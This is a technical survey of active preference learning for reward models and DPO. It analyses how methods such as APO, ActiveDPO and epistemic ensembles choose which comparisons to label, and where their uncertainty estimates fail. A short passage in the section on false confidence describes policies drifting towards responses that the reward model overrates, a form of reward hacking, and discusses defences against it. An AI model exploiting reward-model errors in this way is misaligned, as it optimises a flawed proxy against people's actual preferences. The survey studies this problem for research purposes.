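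Parameter uncertainty alone fails in the opposite way. It selects (1, 1) whatever θ̂ is, even when the outcome is 88% certain.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, built a synthetic test with 100 pairs and 15 features that resembles the (0, 0.1) case. Sixty pairs had feature differences of length 1, clear winners and varied directions. The other 40 had feature differences of length 0.15 and tiny reward gaps, and their differences shared one direction except in the component that determined the gap. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the 40 close pairs and neglected the other directions. After about 10,000 labels, and also after 20,000, it had settled the order of far fewer pairs than the other methods.

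### Labelling the most uncertain reward gap

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, choose comparisons by parameter uncertainty. In each round, their method, APO, fits θ̂ to the labels so far and picks the prompt and two responses with the largest zᵀH⁻¹z, where H is I(θ̂) plus a small multiple of the identity. The current estimate affects the choice only through the weights on past comparisons in H.

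APO leaves out the candidate's own label variance, which makes sense because it aims to minimise the largest shortfall over all prompts, as does ODPO, the method of Scheid and colleagues. A gap that is probably large but very uncertain can still lead to a serious mistake. As in the proof for ODPO, the shortfall is first shown to be at most a confidence radius, of order √d, times the uncertainty √(zᵀH⁻¹z) of an estimated gap. APO labels the most uncertain pair available in every round, so this gap was never more uncertain than the pair being labelled. Each label reduces the uncertainty in its own direction, so the uncertainty of the labelled pairs falls, on average, like √(κd/T), where T is the number of labels and κ is 1 divided by the smallest possible label variance.

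The shortfall is therefore of order d√(κ/T), ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the assumed bound on θ. ODPO's shortfall shrinks at a similar rate without any adaptation, so the guarantee doesn't show that adapting to the labels helps.

Das and colleagues also prove that choosing prompts uniformly can fail. In their example, all but one of N prompts have the feature difference (1, 0), and the last has (−1/2, √3/2). The true parameters give every prompt the same large reward gap. If the developer labels far fewer than N prompts, chosen at random, the last prompt will probably not be among them. The fitted model then picks the worse response for that prompt, and the loss is the whole reward gap. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this happens at least 98% of the time, and the loss is 9.2.

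But that is the loss on the worst prompt, and the average loss over all 10,000 prompts is less than 0.001. The example is a good argument against random selection if a rare kind of prompt matters a great deal, as a medical emergency might, but a weak one if the developer cares about average quality.

For their experiments, Das and colleagues simplified APO by replacing H with the unweighted sum of z zᵀ and labeling the B most uncertain pairs at once. With fixed features, neither θ̂ nor the labels affect which pairs this version picks, so a developer could compute the entire selection in advance. The experiments therefore test whether covering more directions helps, but not whether using earlier labels to choose later pairs does.

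On IMDb film reviews, with GPT-2 and a pool of 5,000 pairs, a reward model trained on 5% of the pool chosen by APO was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A policy trained with the reward model from APO's choice of 10% won 60% to 40% against a policy trained with the best reward model from randomly chosen pairs. A sentiment classifier supplied the labels and always preferred the more positive text, so they had none of the noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

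The second experiment used gemma-2b and single-turn prompts from Anthropic's HH data. APO's reward models were again more accurate, and its policy won 60% to 40% with 2,000 labels on each side. Another reward model, rather than people, judged the responses. To make careful selection matter, Das and colleagues had raised the share of close pairs, those with a reward difference between −1 and 1, from 43% in the original data to 56% in the pool. APO's advantage could therefore be smaller on an ordinary pool.

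### Labelling pairs whose order is still in doubt

A developer who only wants to put each pair in the right order doesn't need a precise estimate of every gap in reward. If the confidence interval for a gap runs from 1 to 5, the order is settled even though the interval is wide. An interval from −0.2 to 0.3 is narrower but leaves the order open. APO would choose the first pair to label, while Zhao and Jun's method would choose the second.

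They start from the best design for someone who already knows θ⋆. It minimises the largest value of

zᵀH⁻¹z / (θ⋆·z)²

over the pairs in the pool, where H is now the average of σ'(θ⋆·z) z zᵀ under the design. G-optimality has the same numerator without the denominator. Dividing by the squared gap means that a pair with a gap of 0.1 needs an estimate ten times as precise as a pair with a gap of 1.

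The difference can be large. Suppose there are ten pairs in ten separate directions, nine with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. Zhao and Jun show that the number of labels a pair needs is proportional to 1/(σ'(θ⋆·z)(θ⋆·z)²), which is about 5 for each of the nine and 401 for the last. APO keeps the uncertainty of all ten gaps roughly equal, so it keeps labelling the nine easy pairs until it has resolved the hard one, and needs about 11 times as many labels in total. In general, with d directions and a smallest gap of ε, the number of labels grows as d/ε² for APO and as d + 1/ε² for their greedy method.

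In this example, though, the better method uses 90% of its labels on a pair whose better response wins only 52.5% of the time. Getting that pair wrong would lower a policy's reward by 0.1 units. Ranking every pair correctly is a different goal from training a good policy, and Zhao and Jun leave open how their reward models affect the trained policy.

Their main algorithm approximates the ideal design without knowing θ⋆. After a warm-up batch from a G-optimal design, it works in rounds. Each round computes a design for the pairs whose order is still uncertain, collects enough labeled comparisons to estimate their gaps to within a tolerance, removes every pair whose estimated gap exceeds the tolerance, and halves the tolerance. When no pairs remain, the estimated order of every pair is correct with high probability.

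The main term in the number of labels is proportional to the minimum of the ratio above, so easy problems need fewer labels than hard ones. Zhao and Jun also prove that no method with the same reliability can improve on this term by more than logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the largest gap. This is a sharper kind of guarantee than the worst-case rates of Das and colleagues and of Scheid and colleagues, but it doesn't cover the warm-up, which also requires the developer to know a lower limit on the label variance. For the synthetic test with 100 pairs and 15 features, the warm-up formula gives roughly six million labels at a 5% failure rate, while the version Zhao and Jun ran used 75.

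The greedy method is simpler and has no warm-up. It labels the pair with the largest value of

D(z) − |θ̂·z|,

where D(z) is the half-width of the confidence interval for the pair's gap. The value is positive only if the interval contains zero. With D(z) set to two standard errors, this rule makes the same choices as the determinant score in the worked round: (0, 1) if θ̂ is (2, 0), and (1, 1) if θ̂ is (0, 0).

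Zhao and Jun tested the greedy method on Anthropic's HH data. They trained only a linear reward on fixed embeddings from Gemma 2 (2B), labelled 50 pairs at a time, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The greedy method predicted held-out preferences better than random selection, uncertainty sampling, APO, D-optimal design and a method for streaming data. D-optimal design did well early and then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up. This fits the formula, since D(z) dominates when intervals are wide and |θ̂·z| matters more as they shrink.

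They then used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and scored the picks with two larger reward models. The greedy method's picks scored higher than those of all five alternatives at all three label budgets. Its lead over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero, so the evidence is fairly weak that it beats a good design that ignores the size of the gaps.

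### Sampling in proportion to label variance

Outcome uncertainty on its own works better when all feature differences have the same length, as they do when each item has its own parameter. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) study a case like this in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, where the goal is to learn which language model answers each kind of prompt best. For each new prompt, their method draws a pair of models with probability proportional to the estimated label variance m̂(1 − m̂), where m̂ is the estimated chance that the first model wins. If one model is estimated to win 90% of the time, the variance is 0.09, so the method compares that pair a little over a third as often as an evenly matched pair.

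The rule ignores how many labels a pair already has. Roy and colleagues give the example of two evenly matched pairs, one with 100 labels and one with 80. The rule treats them alike, although the second needs labels more.

They prove that the expected loss shrinks like 1/√T, the best possible rate. Uniform sampling should achieve this rate too, because it also gives every pair a fixed share of the labels. Weighting by variance may not improve the constant factor in that rate either. Their estimator divides each label's prediction error by the probability w of choosing that pair, so a pair with label variance v contributes v/w to the variance of the result. For two equally important pairs with label variances of 0.25 and 0.09, uniform sampling gives contributions of 0.50 and 0.18, while variance-weighted sampling gives 0.34 for each. The total is 0.68 either way, although variance weighting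 reduces the larger contribution. Sampling in proportion to the standard deviation, √v, would lower the total to 0.64.

In simulations with 1,000 labels, the method usually had a lower loss than uniform sampling. The results on real comparisons vary more. On MT-Bench, which has 80 questions in eight categories and answers from six models, the learned rankings agreed with nearly 80% of the recorded preferences after 100 labels, while uniform sampling did barely better than guessing. This large a difference is hard to explain by the sampling rule alone, since the rule shifts labels between pairs only moderately. The method also did clearly better on about 33,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. It did no better than uniform sampling on newer data from the same platform, limited to the five models with the most comparisons, and neither did much better than guessing after 300 labels. Roy and colleagues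 suggest that these models are too evenly matched within each category. If so, all the label variances are close to 0.25, and the method samples almost uniformly.

### When the early estimate is poor

Choosing comparisons based on a bad estimate can prevent the estimate from improving. Suppose response A has a true advantage of 1 over response B. A has a 21% chance of winning all of their first five comparisons. If those are the only labels on the pair, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is infinite and the estimated label variance is zero, so a rule that selects pairs by that variance would never select this pair again.

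A penalty in the fit keeps the estimate finite. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes an alternative, David Firth's bias correction, which for a single pair amounts to adding half a win and half a loss. Five wins out of five then give an estimated gap of log 11, or 2.4, and a label variance of 0.076, which is low but not zero, so the pair will get more labels.

As further safeguards, Roy and colleagues choose pairs uniformly at first, for 100 of the 1,000 labels in their simulations, and never let an estimated probability get too close to 0 or 1.

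The determinant score is less sensitive to this mistake. Suppose a pair's feature difference z has length 1, and n labels on that pair are the only information about its direction. The information in that direction is then n·σ'(θ̂·z). The score divides the label variance, σ'(θ̂·z), by this information, so the variance cancels and the score is 1/n for any finite θ̂. A pair with few labels therefore keeps a high score even when its predicted label is nearly certain. The variance cancels only if the developer recomputes the matrix at the current θ̂, as in step 2.

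### Redundant batches

Labellers usually label pairs in batches, and the highest-scoring pairs are often near-copies. Suppose the developer in the worked round has the estimate θ̂ = (0, 0), needs a batch of 100, and has many pairs of each kind. If the scores stay fixed within the batch, all 100 labels go to (1, 1), and the variance of the second parameter is 0.062. If the developer updates the inverse after each choice, the first 20 labels go to (1, 1) and the rest alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 1). This puts 60 labels on (1, 1) and 40 on (0, 1), and the variance is 0.042, about a third lower.

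The practical version of APO keeps its scores fixed within a batch, so it can have this problem. Das and colleagues found higher reward accuracy on the HH data with 20 batches than with 5 for the same number of labels. Less redundancy may be part of the reason, but their method also trains the reward model after every batch, so more batches could mean more training. The rank-one update would have reduced the redundancy without extra rounds of labelling.

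### Inference from adaptively chosen labels

The covariance formula I⁻¹ assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the labels. Active selection breaks this assumption and can bias simple estimates. Suppose A and B are equally good, and a developer collects a second label only if A loses the first comparison. Half the time A wins the first comparison, and its share of wins is 100%. Otherwise its share is 50% or 0%, with equal probability. On average, A's share is 62.5%, although its true chance of winning is 50%.

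Zhao and Jun label every selected pair again at the end and fit the final θ̂ to the new labels only. The choice of pairs is then independent of the labels used in the fit, so the ordinary confidence intervals apply. This requires roughly twice as many labels. They could not do this on the HH data, where each pair has a single recorded label, but held-out accuracy can be measured without the intervals.

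Roy and colleagues keep all their labels and divide each prediction error by the probability of having chosen that pair, which removes the bias caused by labelling some pairs more often than others. This requires random selection with known probabilities. The method can't correct a rule that always takes the highest-scoring pair, because every other pair then has no chance of being chosen. When some probabilities are very small, a few labels can dominate the estimate, since a pair chosen with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 100.

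Das and colleagues use a confidence region that remains valid when earlier labels influence later choices. It requires neither new labels nor random selection, but its radius grows with √d, where d is the number of features. With 4,096 features, √d is 64, which would make the resulting intervals too wide to be of much use. The interval that Zhao and Jun use for a single gap does not have this factor.

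A developer who only needs to know how accurate the reward model is can test it on a random sample of labelled pairs kept out of both selection and training. Accuracy on the actively selected pairs would be misleading, because a rule that favours close calls fills the dataset with pairs that are hard to predict.

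## Measuring uncertainty in neural reward models

The determinant score requires the inverse of an information matrix with one row and one column per parameter. With the 4,096 fixed features of LLaMA 7B, that matrix has 17 million entries. For a reward model with nine billion weights, all of them trained, it has about 8 × 10¹⁹. Because the matrix is symmetric, only half of it needs to be stored, but that would still take about 160 exabytes, and inverting the matrix would take around 10³⁰ operations.

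A standard identity avoids building the matrix. Let g be a candidate pair's gradient difference, and let G have one row for each labelled pair, containing its gradient difference times the square root of its label variance. With a penalty λ on the size of the weights, the variance of the candidate's reward gap is

gᵀ(GᵀG + λI)⁻¹g = (1/λ) [ ‖g‖² − gᵀGᵀ(GGᵀ + λI)⁻¹Gg ].

The matrix GGᵀ has one row per label instead of one per weight, so for 20,000 labels it would fit on a single machine. The gradients would not fit, because 20,000 vectors of nine billion numbers take up about 720 terabytes. Every training step also changes all of them. Practical methods therefore replace the gradient with something much shorter or avoid gradients entirely.

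| Substitute | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the last layer | Uncertainty about the final weights | Uncertainty about how earlier layers compute the features |
| Compressed gradients | Sensitivity of the reward gap to weights throughout the network | Detail lost in compression and, in ActiveDPO, the label variance |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | Nonlinear effects and large uncertainties | Any error that all members share |

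### Information in the last layer

The cheapest substitute treats the output of the last hidden layer as a fixed feature vector and applies the linear theory to it. Shen and colleagues call their version D-opt. Using the features and predictions of the current reward model, it looks for the batch C that maximises

det( Σ_{i∈C} p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) zᵢ zᵢᵀ ),

where p̂ᵢ is the estimated probability that the first response wins. A past-aware version adds the information from earlier labels before taking the determinant.

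There are too many possible batches of 500 from 20,000 candidates to try them all, so Shen and colleagues use an approximation. They give every candidate a weight of 1, calculate how fast the determinant changes with each weight, and keep the pairs with the highest rates. For D-opt, the rate is proportional to p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) zᵢᵀM⁻¹zᵢ, where M is the information matrix of the whole candidate pool. This is the determinant score with M calculated from the pool instead of the labelled data, so it gives higher scores to pairs in directions that are rare in the pool.

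Last-layer methods underestimate the variance of a reward gap because they ignore the earlier layers. If A is the block of the full information matrix for the final weights, the variance is zᵀA⁻¹z plus a second term that is never negative, and these methods compute only the first term.

The second term can be larger than the first. Suppose the earlier layers compute accuracy but not flattery, because no training pair differed in flattery. Two equally accurate responses then have identical features even if one flatters the user. Their feature difference is zero, so the estimated variance is zero, and the rule never selects the pair that would show how people react to flattery.

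Shen and colleagues tested the method on the helpful and harmless parts of Anthropic's HH data, using 40,000 training prompts, with responses generated by Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3 8B. Their reward model was a network with three hidden layers of 64 units that took a fixed embedding of the prompt and response as input. The labels came from existing reward models. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, sampled 20,000 candidate pairs, and labelled between 125 and 1,000 of them.

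The alternatives included uncertainty sampling, choosing the largest estimated gaps, and maximising the unweighted determinant. They also included coresets, which look for a small dataset that gives nearly the same fit as the full one, and BatchBALD, a Bayesian method that chooses the labels expected to be most informative about the parameters. On 2,000 test prompts with 500 responses each, both versions of D-opt ranked responses more accurately and picked better ones in best-of-500 sampling, and their results varied less over five runs. The unweighted determinant differs from D-opt only in leaving out the label variance, p̂(1 − p̂), so D-opt's lead over it is evidence that using the current reward estimate improves the choice of pairs.

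D-opt also did better with smaller batches and more frequent retraining. Retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes because the language model's weights never changed. Shen and colleagues suspect that the last layer works well because pretrained embeddings already make the reward nearly linear. If so, the method would be less reliable with poorer embeddings. The experiment also doesn't show how the method performs when the whole language model is trained.

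### Comparing responses to different prompts

Shen and colleagues also let the selection rules pair responses to different prompts. This made learning more efficient in most cases, whichever rule chose the pairs, and D-opt remained the best. Uncertainty sampling improved the most, probably because the two responses to a prompt with the closest estimated rewards are often near-paraphrases, whereas equally good responses to different prompts usually have very different features.

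Human labels may not give the same result. A reward model scores every response, so it can compare any two, even responses to different prompts. But if its training data only compare responses to the same prompt, the difference between its scores on two prompts may mean little, and agreement with such differences counted as success in the experiment.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons make sense only if one reward scale covers all prompts. They find this plausible for prompts that differ by one word but mean the same thing. For unrelated prompts, what makes a response good may differ so much that labels for one prompt are little help in judging responses to another.

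### Gradients of the DPO objective

In DPO, the uncertainty that matters is uncertainty about the policy's own weights. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, make the usual assumption that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in last-layer features. The information matrix is then

β² Σᵢ μᵢ(1 − μᵢ) zᵢ zᵢᵀ, with μᵢ = σ(β(θ·zᵢ − bᵢ)),

where bᵢ is the log of the ratio between the two responses' probabilities under the reference policy. This offset changes which pairs count as close. If the reference policy is ten times as likely to produce A as B, and the current policy is too, the implicit reward gap is zero and the predicted label is a coin flip.

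Their algorithm, ADPO, repeatedly adds the pair with the largest β²μᵢ(1 − μᵢ) zᵢᵀH⁻¹zᵢ, where H is the information collected so far plus a small multiple of the identity. To save time, they refit θ only when the number of labels reaches a power of two, and score only 256 random candidates at each step. A variant, ADPO+, is for datasets that already have labels. It estimates θ from all the labels and then picks a subset to train on, which saves computation but not labelling.

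Kveton and colleagues prove for both algorithms that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in the dataset's implicit reward gaps is of order d√(log(1/δ)/n), ignoring other logarithmic factors. An error of ε in a gap changes the predicted choice probability by at most ε/4.

The proof allows only one label per prompt, so it has to assume the data are diverse enough that no pair in the dataset, including those already labelled, scores more than κ times as high as the pair chosen next. The proof gives no upper limit for κ. If only one pair provides information about some feature, that pair's score stays high after its single label while the other pairs' scores fall, so κ keeps growing and the guarantee fails.

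They tested the algorithms on 65,536 simulated comparisons with 384 image features. On CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, ADPO+ needed less than a quarter of the data to match the lowest maximum error of uniform selection, and less than half to match that of APO. But ADPO+ had used all 65,536 labels to estimate θ before choosing any pairs. ADPO, which did not have this advantage, never had a higher maximum error than uniform selection or APO, and at larger sample sizes it did better than both on all three measures of error.

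The gains were less clear with language models. On 5,000 pairs from Nectar, with Llama-3.2 (3B) and Phi-3, ADPO+ had the best likelihood and the widest margins, while ADPO was among the best three of five methods at larger sample sizes. No method was clearly best in accuracy. These measures are averages over all 5,000 pairs, so with 4,096 training labels, most test pairs were also training pairs.

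Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, drop the assumption of linearity. They take the gradient of the implicit reward with respect to the network's weights and select the pair with the largest

√(gᵀV⁻¹g), where V = Σ g gᵀ over the labelled pairs.

Like APO, this rule leaves out the candidate's label variance.

Two steps make the gradients small enough to store. LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of the original weights, reduces the gradient to 1–2% of its full size. A random projection then compresses it to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the inner products between gradients. For 3,000 candidate pairs and a seven-billion-parameter model, the projection cuts storage from about a terabyte to about 100 megabytes. Performance improved as the number of dimensions rose to 8,192 and then levelled off.

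At 50 labels per round, V remains singular for more than 160 rounds, so in practice a small multiple of the identity must be added to it. During those rounds, the score mainly measures how much of g lies outside the directions covered by earlier labels.

Lin and colleagues scale the gradients to length 1 so that the length of a response doesn't influence selection. To justify this, they say in one place that longer texts have smaller gradients and in another that they have larger ones. Both can be true, because the gradient of a log-probability summed over words tends to grow with length, while the gradient of the average log-probability per word tends to shrink. Scaling helped on WebGPT, a dataset of long answers, and made little difference on TLDR, a dataset of Reddit summaries.

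Lin and colleagues also prove that the error in a reward gap is at most a multiple of the selection score plus a remainder ε. The proof covers very wide, fully connected networks whose gradients barely change during training. For a network with 32 layers of 4,096 units each, the width and depth factors in ε alone exceed 20,000, while the assumptions limit reward gaps to 2. They acknowledge that part of the theory is unproven for transformers, the kind of network that language models use. The theorem motivates the score but doesn't provide usable error bars.

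In experiments with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, models trained on comparisons chosen by ActiveDPO generally earned higher average rewards than models trained on comparisons chosen by APO, at random or by a method based on estimated reward gaps. The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results, on only 100 prompts per task. ActiveDPO also generated new responses as the policy improved, while the APO baseline didn't, so fresher responses may account for part of ActiveDPO's lead over APO.

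Another of their experiments supports using the target model's own gradients. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B separately on two datasets, then trained both versions on each of three sets of preferences. One set gave the best result for one version and the worst for the other.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble estimates uncertainty without an information matrix. Developers fit several reward models that differ in their starting weights or training labels, and measure how much the models' predictions for a pair vary. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), with agents that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. They trained each reward model on a resampled version of the labels and asked people to compare the pairs on which the predictions varied most. In a linear model with plenty of data, the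 variance of the estimated gap across models trained on resampled labels is approximately zᵀI⁻¹z.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) brought uncertainty-guided selection to language models in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. The method significantly improved the reward model, but they kept the language model fixed. Asghari and colleagues later updated both models in their exploration experiment at Google DeepMind.

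Training a hundred separate nine-billion-parameter models would take far too much compute, so the reward model is an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input Z. Each value of Z gives a different plausible reward function. All the functions share one backbone (the language model without its output layer), which feeds 100 pairs of small networks called heads. In each pair, one head, the prior network, keeps its random starting weights, and the other trains on the labels. The reward for a given Z includes the outputs of both. A separate head gives the ordinary reward estimate, and only its training changes the backbone.

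The prior networks keep the ensemble members from making the same predictions everywhere. On labelled pairs, each trained head learns to offset its random prior network. Far from the labelled pairs, the head has not learned to do this, so the random differences between members remain.

For each prompt, the method labels the pair with the largest variance, over Z = 1 to 100, of the predicted choice probability. When the uncertainty is small, this variance is approximately

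σ'(θ̂·z)² · zᵀI⁻¹z.

The determinant score has the same form, but without the square on σ'. Increasing the estimated gap from 0 to 3 therefore reduces the ensemble score by a factor of about 31, but the determinant score by a factor of only 5.5. Dividing the variance by p̂(1 − p̂) would give the determinant score. The approximation becomes inaccurate when the heads disagree strongly. If half the heads estimate a gap of 5 and the other half −5, the variance is close to its maximum of 0.25, as it should be for a pair whose order is completely unknown.

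However, the spread of such an ensemble is not a standard error. Asghari and colleagues apply the same update to every trained head and describe no resampling of labels, so the heads differ only in their random weights. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, the spread from random priors alone shrinks like 1/n, while the correct standard error shrinks like 1/√n. When the correct standard error has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, the spread has fallen to a hundredth, so the ensemble's intervals would be ten times too narrow. The ensemble can still rank pairs sensibly.

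### Features that shift during training

An information matrix computed from old features can be badly wrong after retraining. Suppose a network has two hidden units and the labels so far give the matrix I = diag(100, 1). The developer retrains from new random weights, and the network learns the same reward function with the two units swapped. The correct matrix is now diag(1, 100). For z = (1, 0), the old matrix gives a variance of 0.01 instead of the correct 1.

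A past-aware rule therefore has to recompute the features of every earlier comparison after each round, which takes little compute for a small network on fixed embeddings. ADPO treats the features as fixed throughout selection, so it doesn't account for changes that DPO training makes to them. ActiveDPO recomputes the gradients of all labelled pairs with the new model in each round, which requires another pass through the language model for each pair.

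The epistemic network adapts more gradually. Each new batch of labels updates the backbone, and then the heads train on that batch alone. Changing the backbone can disrupt what the heads learned from earlier labels, so they may again disagree about an old pair without any new evidence about it. The method does not guarantee that these changes are small.

### Near-duplicate responses

All three kinds of estimate give a low score to a pair of paraphrases, because their features and gradients are almost the same and every head assigns them nearly equal rewards. Asghari and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. Among sixteen responses, disagreement was lowest for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and highest for the pair "positive" and "Neutral." The network had not yet trained on any preferences, so the pretrained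 embeddings alone distinguished a change of wording from a change of meaning.

Scaling gradients to length 1 could undo this. If the developer scales each response's gradient and then subtracts, the difference between two paraphrases stays small. If the developer subtracts first and then scales the difference, a pair of paraphrases looks as informative as any other pair. Lin and colleagues appear to scale before subtracting, which is safer.

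Nearly identical texts can also differ in an important way. "Take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" differ by one word, and if their embeddings are close, every method here would underestimate how much we could learn from a label comparing them.

### Unfamiliar prompts

Last-layer variance may not reflect that a prompt is new, because anything in the features that depends only on the prompt cancels when one response's features are subtracted from the other's. If two answers to a legal question have the same feature difference z as two answers to a cooking question, both pairs have the same variance, even if all the labels so far are about cooking. Equal variance is correct only if people value the difference equally in both settings.

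Full gradients retain more information about the prompt. The gradient for a weight in an earlier layer depends on the activity of the units that feed into it, and this activity differs between law and cooking prompts even when z doesn't. ActiveDPO is therefore more likely to detect that a prompt is new, if the difference survives compression. It can also give a high score to a meaningless prompt, since a prompt can be new without being important.

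An ensemble of nonlinear heads can react too, because each prior network transforms the two responses' embeddings separately before the subtraction. How strongly it reacts depends on the size and scale of the random networks, which the developer chooses. But Asghari and colleagues use disagreement only to choose between responses to a given prompt, so an unfamiliar prompt doesn't receive extra labels. They list prompt selection as future work.

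### When a small variance is false confidence

All these estimates describe uncertainty within a particular model. If the model can't represent people's preferences, more labels reduce the estimated uncertainty around a wrong answer. Suppose a cautious tone adds 1 to the reward of medical advice and subtracts 1 from the reward of a recipe, but the reward model has a single weight for caution. With 900 medical labels and 100 recipe labels, all on pairs that differ by one unit of caution, the fitted weight is about 0.78 with a standard error of 0.07. The correct weight for recipes is −1, which is 26 standard errors away. The members of an ensemble restricted to the same feature would agree on the same wrong value.

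Selecting pairs with high variance can make overconfidence worse, because pairs on which the model is confidently wrong no longer get labelled. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, go further and use the model's own prediction as the label when it is very confident. This saves human labels when the confidence is justified, but otherwise trains the model on its own mistakes.

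Policy training adds another danger, because the policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates. Liu and colleagues' survey describes two defences: averaging the rewards of an ensemble, and pessimism, which here means subtracting a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from the reward. Neither removes an error that all the members share. Subtracting the uncertainty even steers the policy towards responses with high estimated rewards and little disagreement, which can include responses that every member overrates.

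Developers can check the variance estimates by labelling a random sample of new pairs, grouping them by estimated variance, and measuring the prediction error in each group. The sample should include responses from the trained policy and prompts from outside the training data. If the low-variance group has large errors, the estimate is overconfident for those pairs. The survey notes that researchers have not fully studied how good these local approximations are for deep reward models.

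### Choosing the annotator as well as the pair

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the pair and the annotator together. As in the earlier model of unequal labellers, a reliability s multiplies the reward gap, but each annotator now has a separate s for each category of prompt, such as law or music. Their method selects the combination with the largest

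s² σ'(s θ̂·z) · zᵀI⁻¹z,

where I includes the reliability of everyone who provided earlier labels.

They prove that the most reliable annotator isn't always the most informative. The table shows why by listing the values of the factor s²σ'(s × gap) for three levels of reliability.

| Reliability s | Gap of 0.25 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
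| 4 | 3.15 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Reliable annotators are far more informative than less reliable ones on close pairs. When the gap is large, a very reliable annotator almost always picks the better response, so the labels show which response is better but give little information about the size of the gap. For a given gap, a label is most informative when the annotator's reliability, s, times the gap is about 2.4, so the ideal annotator picks the better response about 92% of the time.

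Liu and colleagues conclude that non-lawyers can be useful for comparing legal answers. This follows from their model, in which unreliable annotators make random mistakes that average out. However, a non-lawyer who consistently prefers confident but wrong answers would bias the reward estimate.

They also prove that, as the number of labels grows, the method approaches the D-optimal design over all combinations of pair and annotator. By the determinant criterion, that design is at least as good as choosing only the pairs or only the annotators. In simulations and on datasets including PRISM, which records who gave each label, they report better reward estimates and best-of-N choices than existing methods. Their batch version takes the highest-scoring combinations at once, so it may select redundant pairs.

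The theory assumes each annotator's reliability is known, but in practice developers have to estimate it from earlier labels. They also have to fix the scale, for example by setting one annotator's reliability to 1, because doubling everyone's reliability and halving θ leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged.

A person's estimated reliability may also be low because their values differ from the group's. Someone who consistently prefers short answers, in a group that mostly prefers long ones, would look unreliable under this model. The method would then rarely choose that person for close comparisons, and the learned reward would move further towards the majority's preferences. Liu and colleagues argue in their survey that researchers must first decide whether to estimate an average preference, the preferences of particular groups, or a separate reward for each person.

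## Generating responses to compare from the current language model

A selection rule can only choose among responses that have already been generated. If one in a thousand of a policy's outputs is of some useful kind, a pool of eight responses has only a 0.8% chance of including one. If training raises the share to one in ten, the chance rises to 57%. Changing the distribution that produces the responses can therefore matter more than choosing well among them.

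### Why fresh responses help

As training changes the policy, labels on the reference policy's responses become less relevant. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) measure this mismatch with a coverage coefficient, C, in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. Let V(π) be the covariance of the features across the responses of a sampling policy π to a prompt, averaged over prompts. C is the smallest number for which C·V(π) is at least V(π⋆) in every direction, where π⋆ is the best policy. A large C means that the best policy's responses vary much more than the sampling policy's in some direction. If the two policies' parameters are a distance r apart, C can be as large as e^(2r).

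They study DPO run in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates both responses in every pair, and DPO trains a new policy on only that round's pairs. A policy closer to π⋆ produces data with better coverage, which brings the next policy closer still.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a fit to n labels has an error of √(C/n), where C = e^(2r), and the reference policy starts at a distance of r = 5. After three batches of 10,000 labels, each collected from the latest policy, the errors are about 1.5, 0.04 and 0.01. Collecting all 30,000 labels from the reference policy leaves an error of 0.86, and reaching 0.01 that way would take about 200 million labels. But the first batch has to be large enough. With batches of 100, the error after the first update is 15, worse than the starting distance of 5.

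Kim and colleagues prove that sampling from the current policy takes on the order of C·log(1/ε) labels to reach an error of ε, where C is the coverage at the start. In the worst case, any method that samples only from the reference policy needs on the order of C/ε² labels. The logarithmic rate can't hold for arbitrarily small ε, because the labels remain noisy even when coverage is perfect. In the calculation above, for example, batches of 10,000 can't bring the error below 0.01. Kim and colleagues also show that designing the first batch with a variant of G-optimality removes the dependence on coverage and requires only two rounds.

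### How sampling from the policy can fail

As a policy improves, its responses become more alike. If it gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5%, two independent samples differ only 9.5% of the time, compared with 50% when the answers are equally likely. Longer responses are rarely identical, but their differences are increasingly in wording. Developers have tried to keep some variety. According to Feng and colleagues, Anthropic has generated responses with models from different stages of training, and the developers of Llama 2 also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is.

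A policy may also never produce the best response. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove this with an example that has only two responses, where the better one is very unlikely under the reference policy. Online DPO samples both responses from the current policy, so it usually compares the worse response with itself and learns nothing. With constant probability, every policy it produces in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best value of J.

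That number of rounds depends heavily on the KL penalty β, and is about 260 for β = 0.02 and 134,000 for β = 0.01. Both values are realistic. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites 0.01 to 0.02 as the best range reported for InstructGPT. The result is consistent with the theory of coverage improvement, because that theory requires a first batch about as large as the coverage coefficient, which is enormous in this example.

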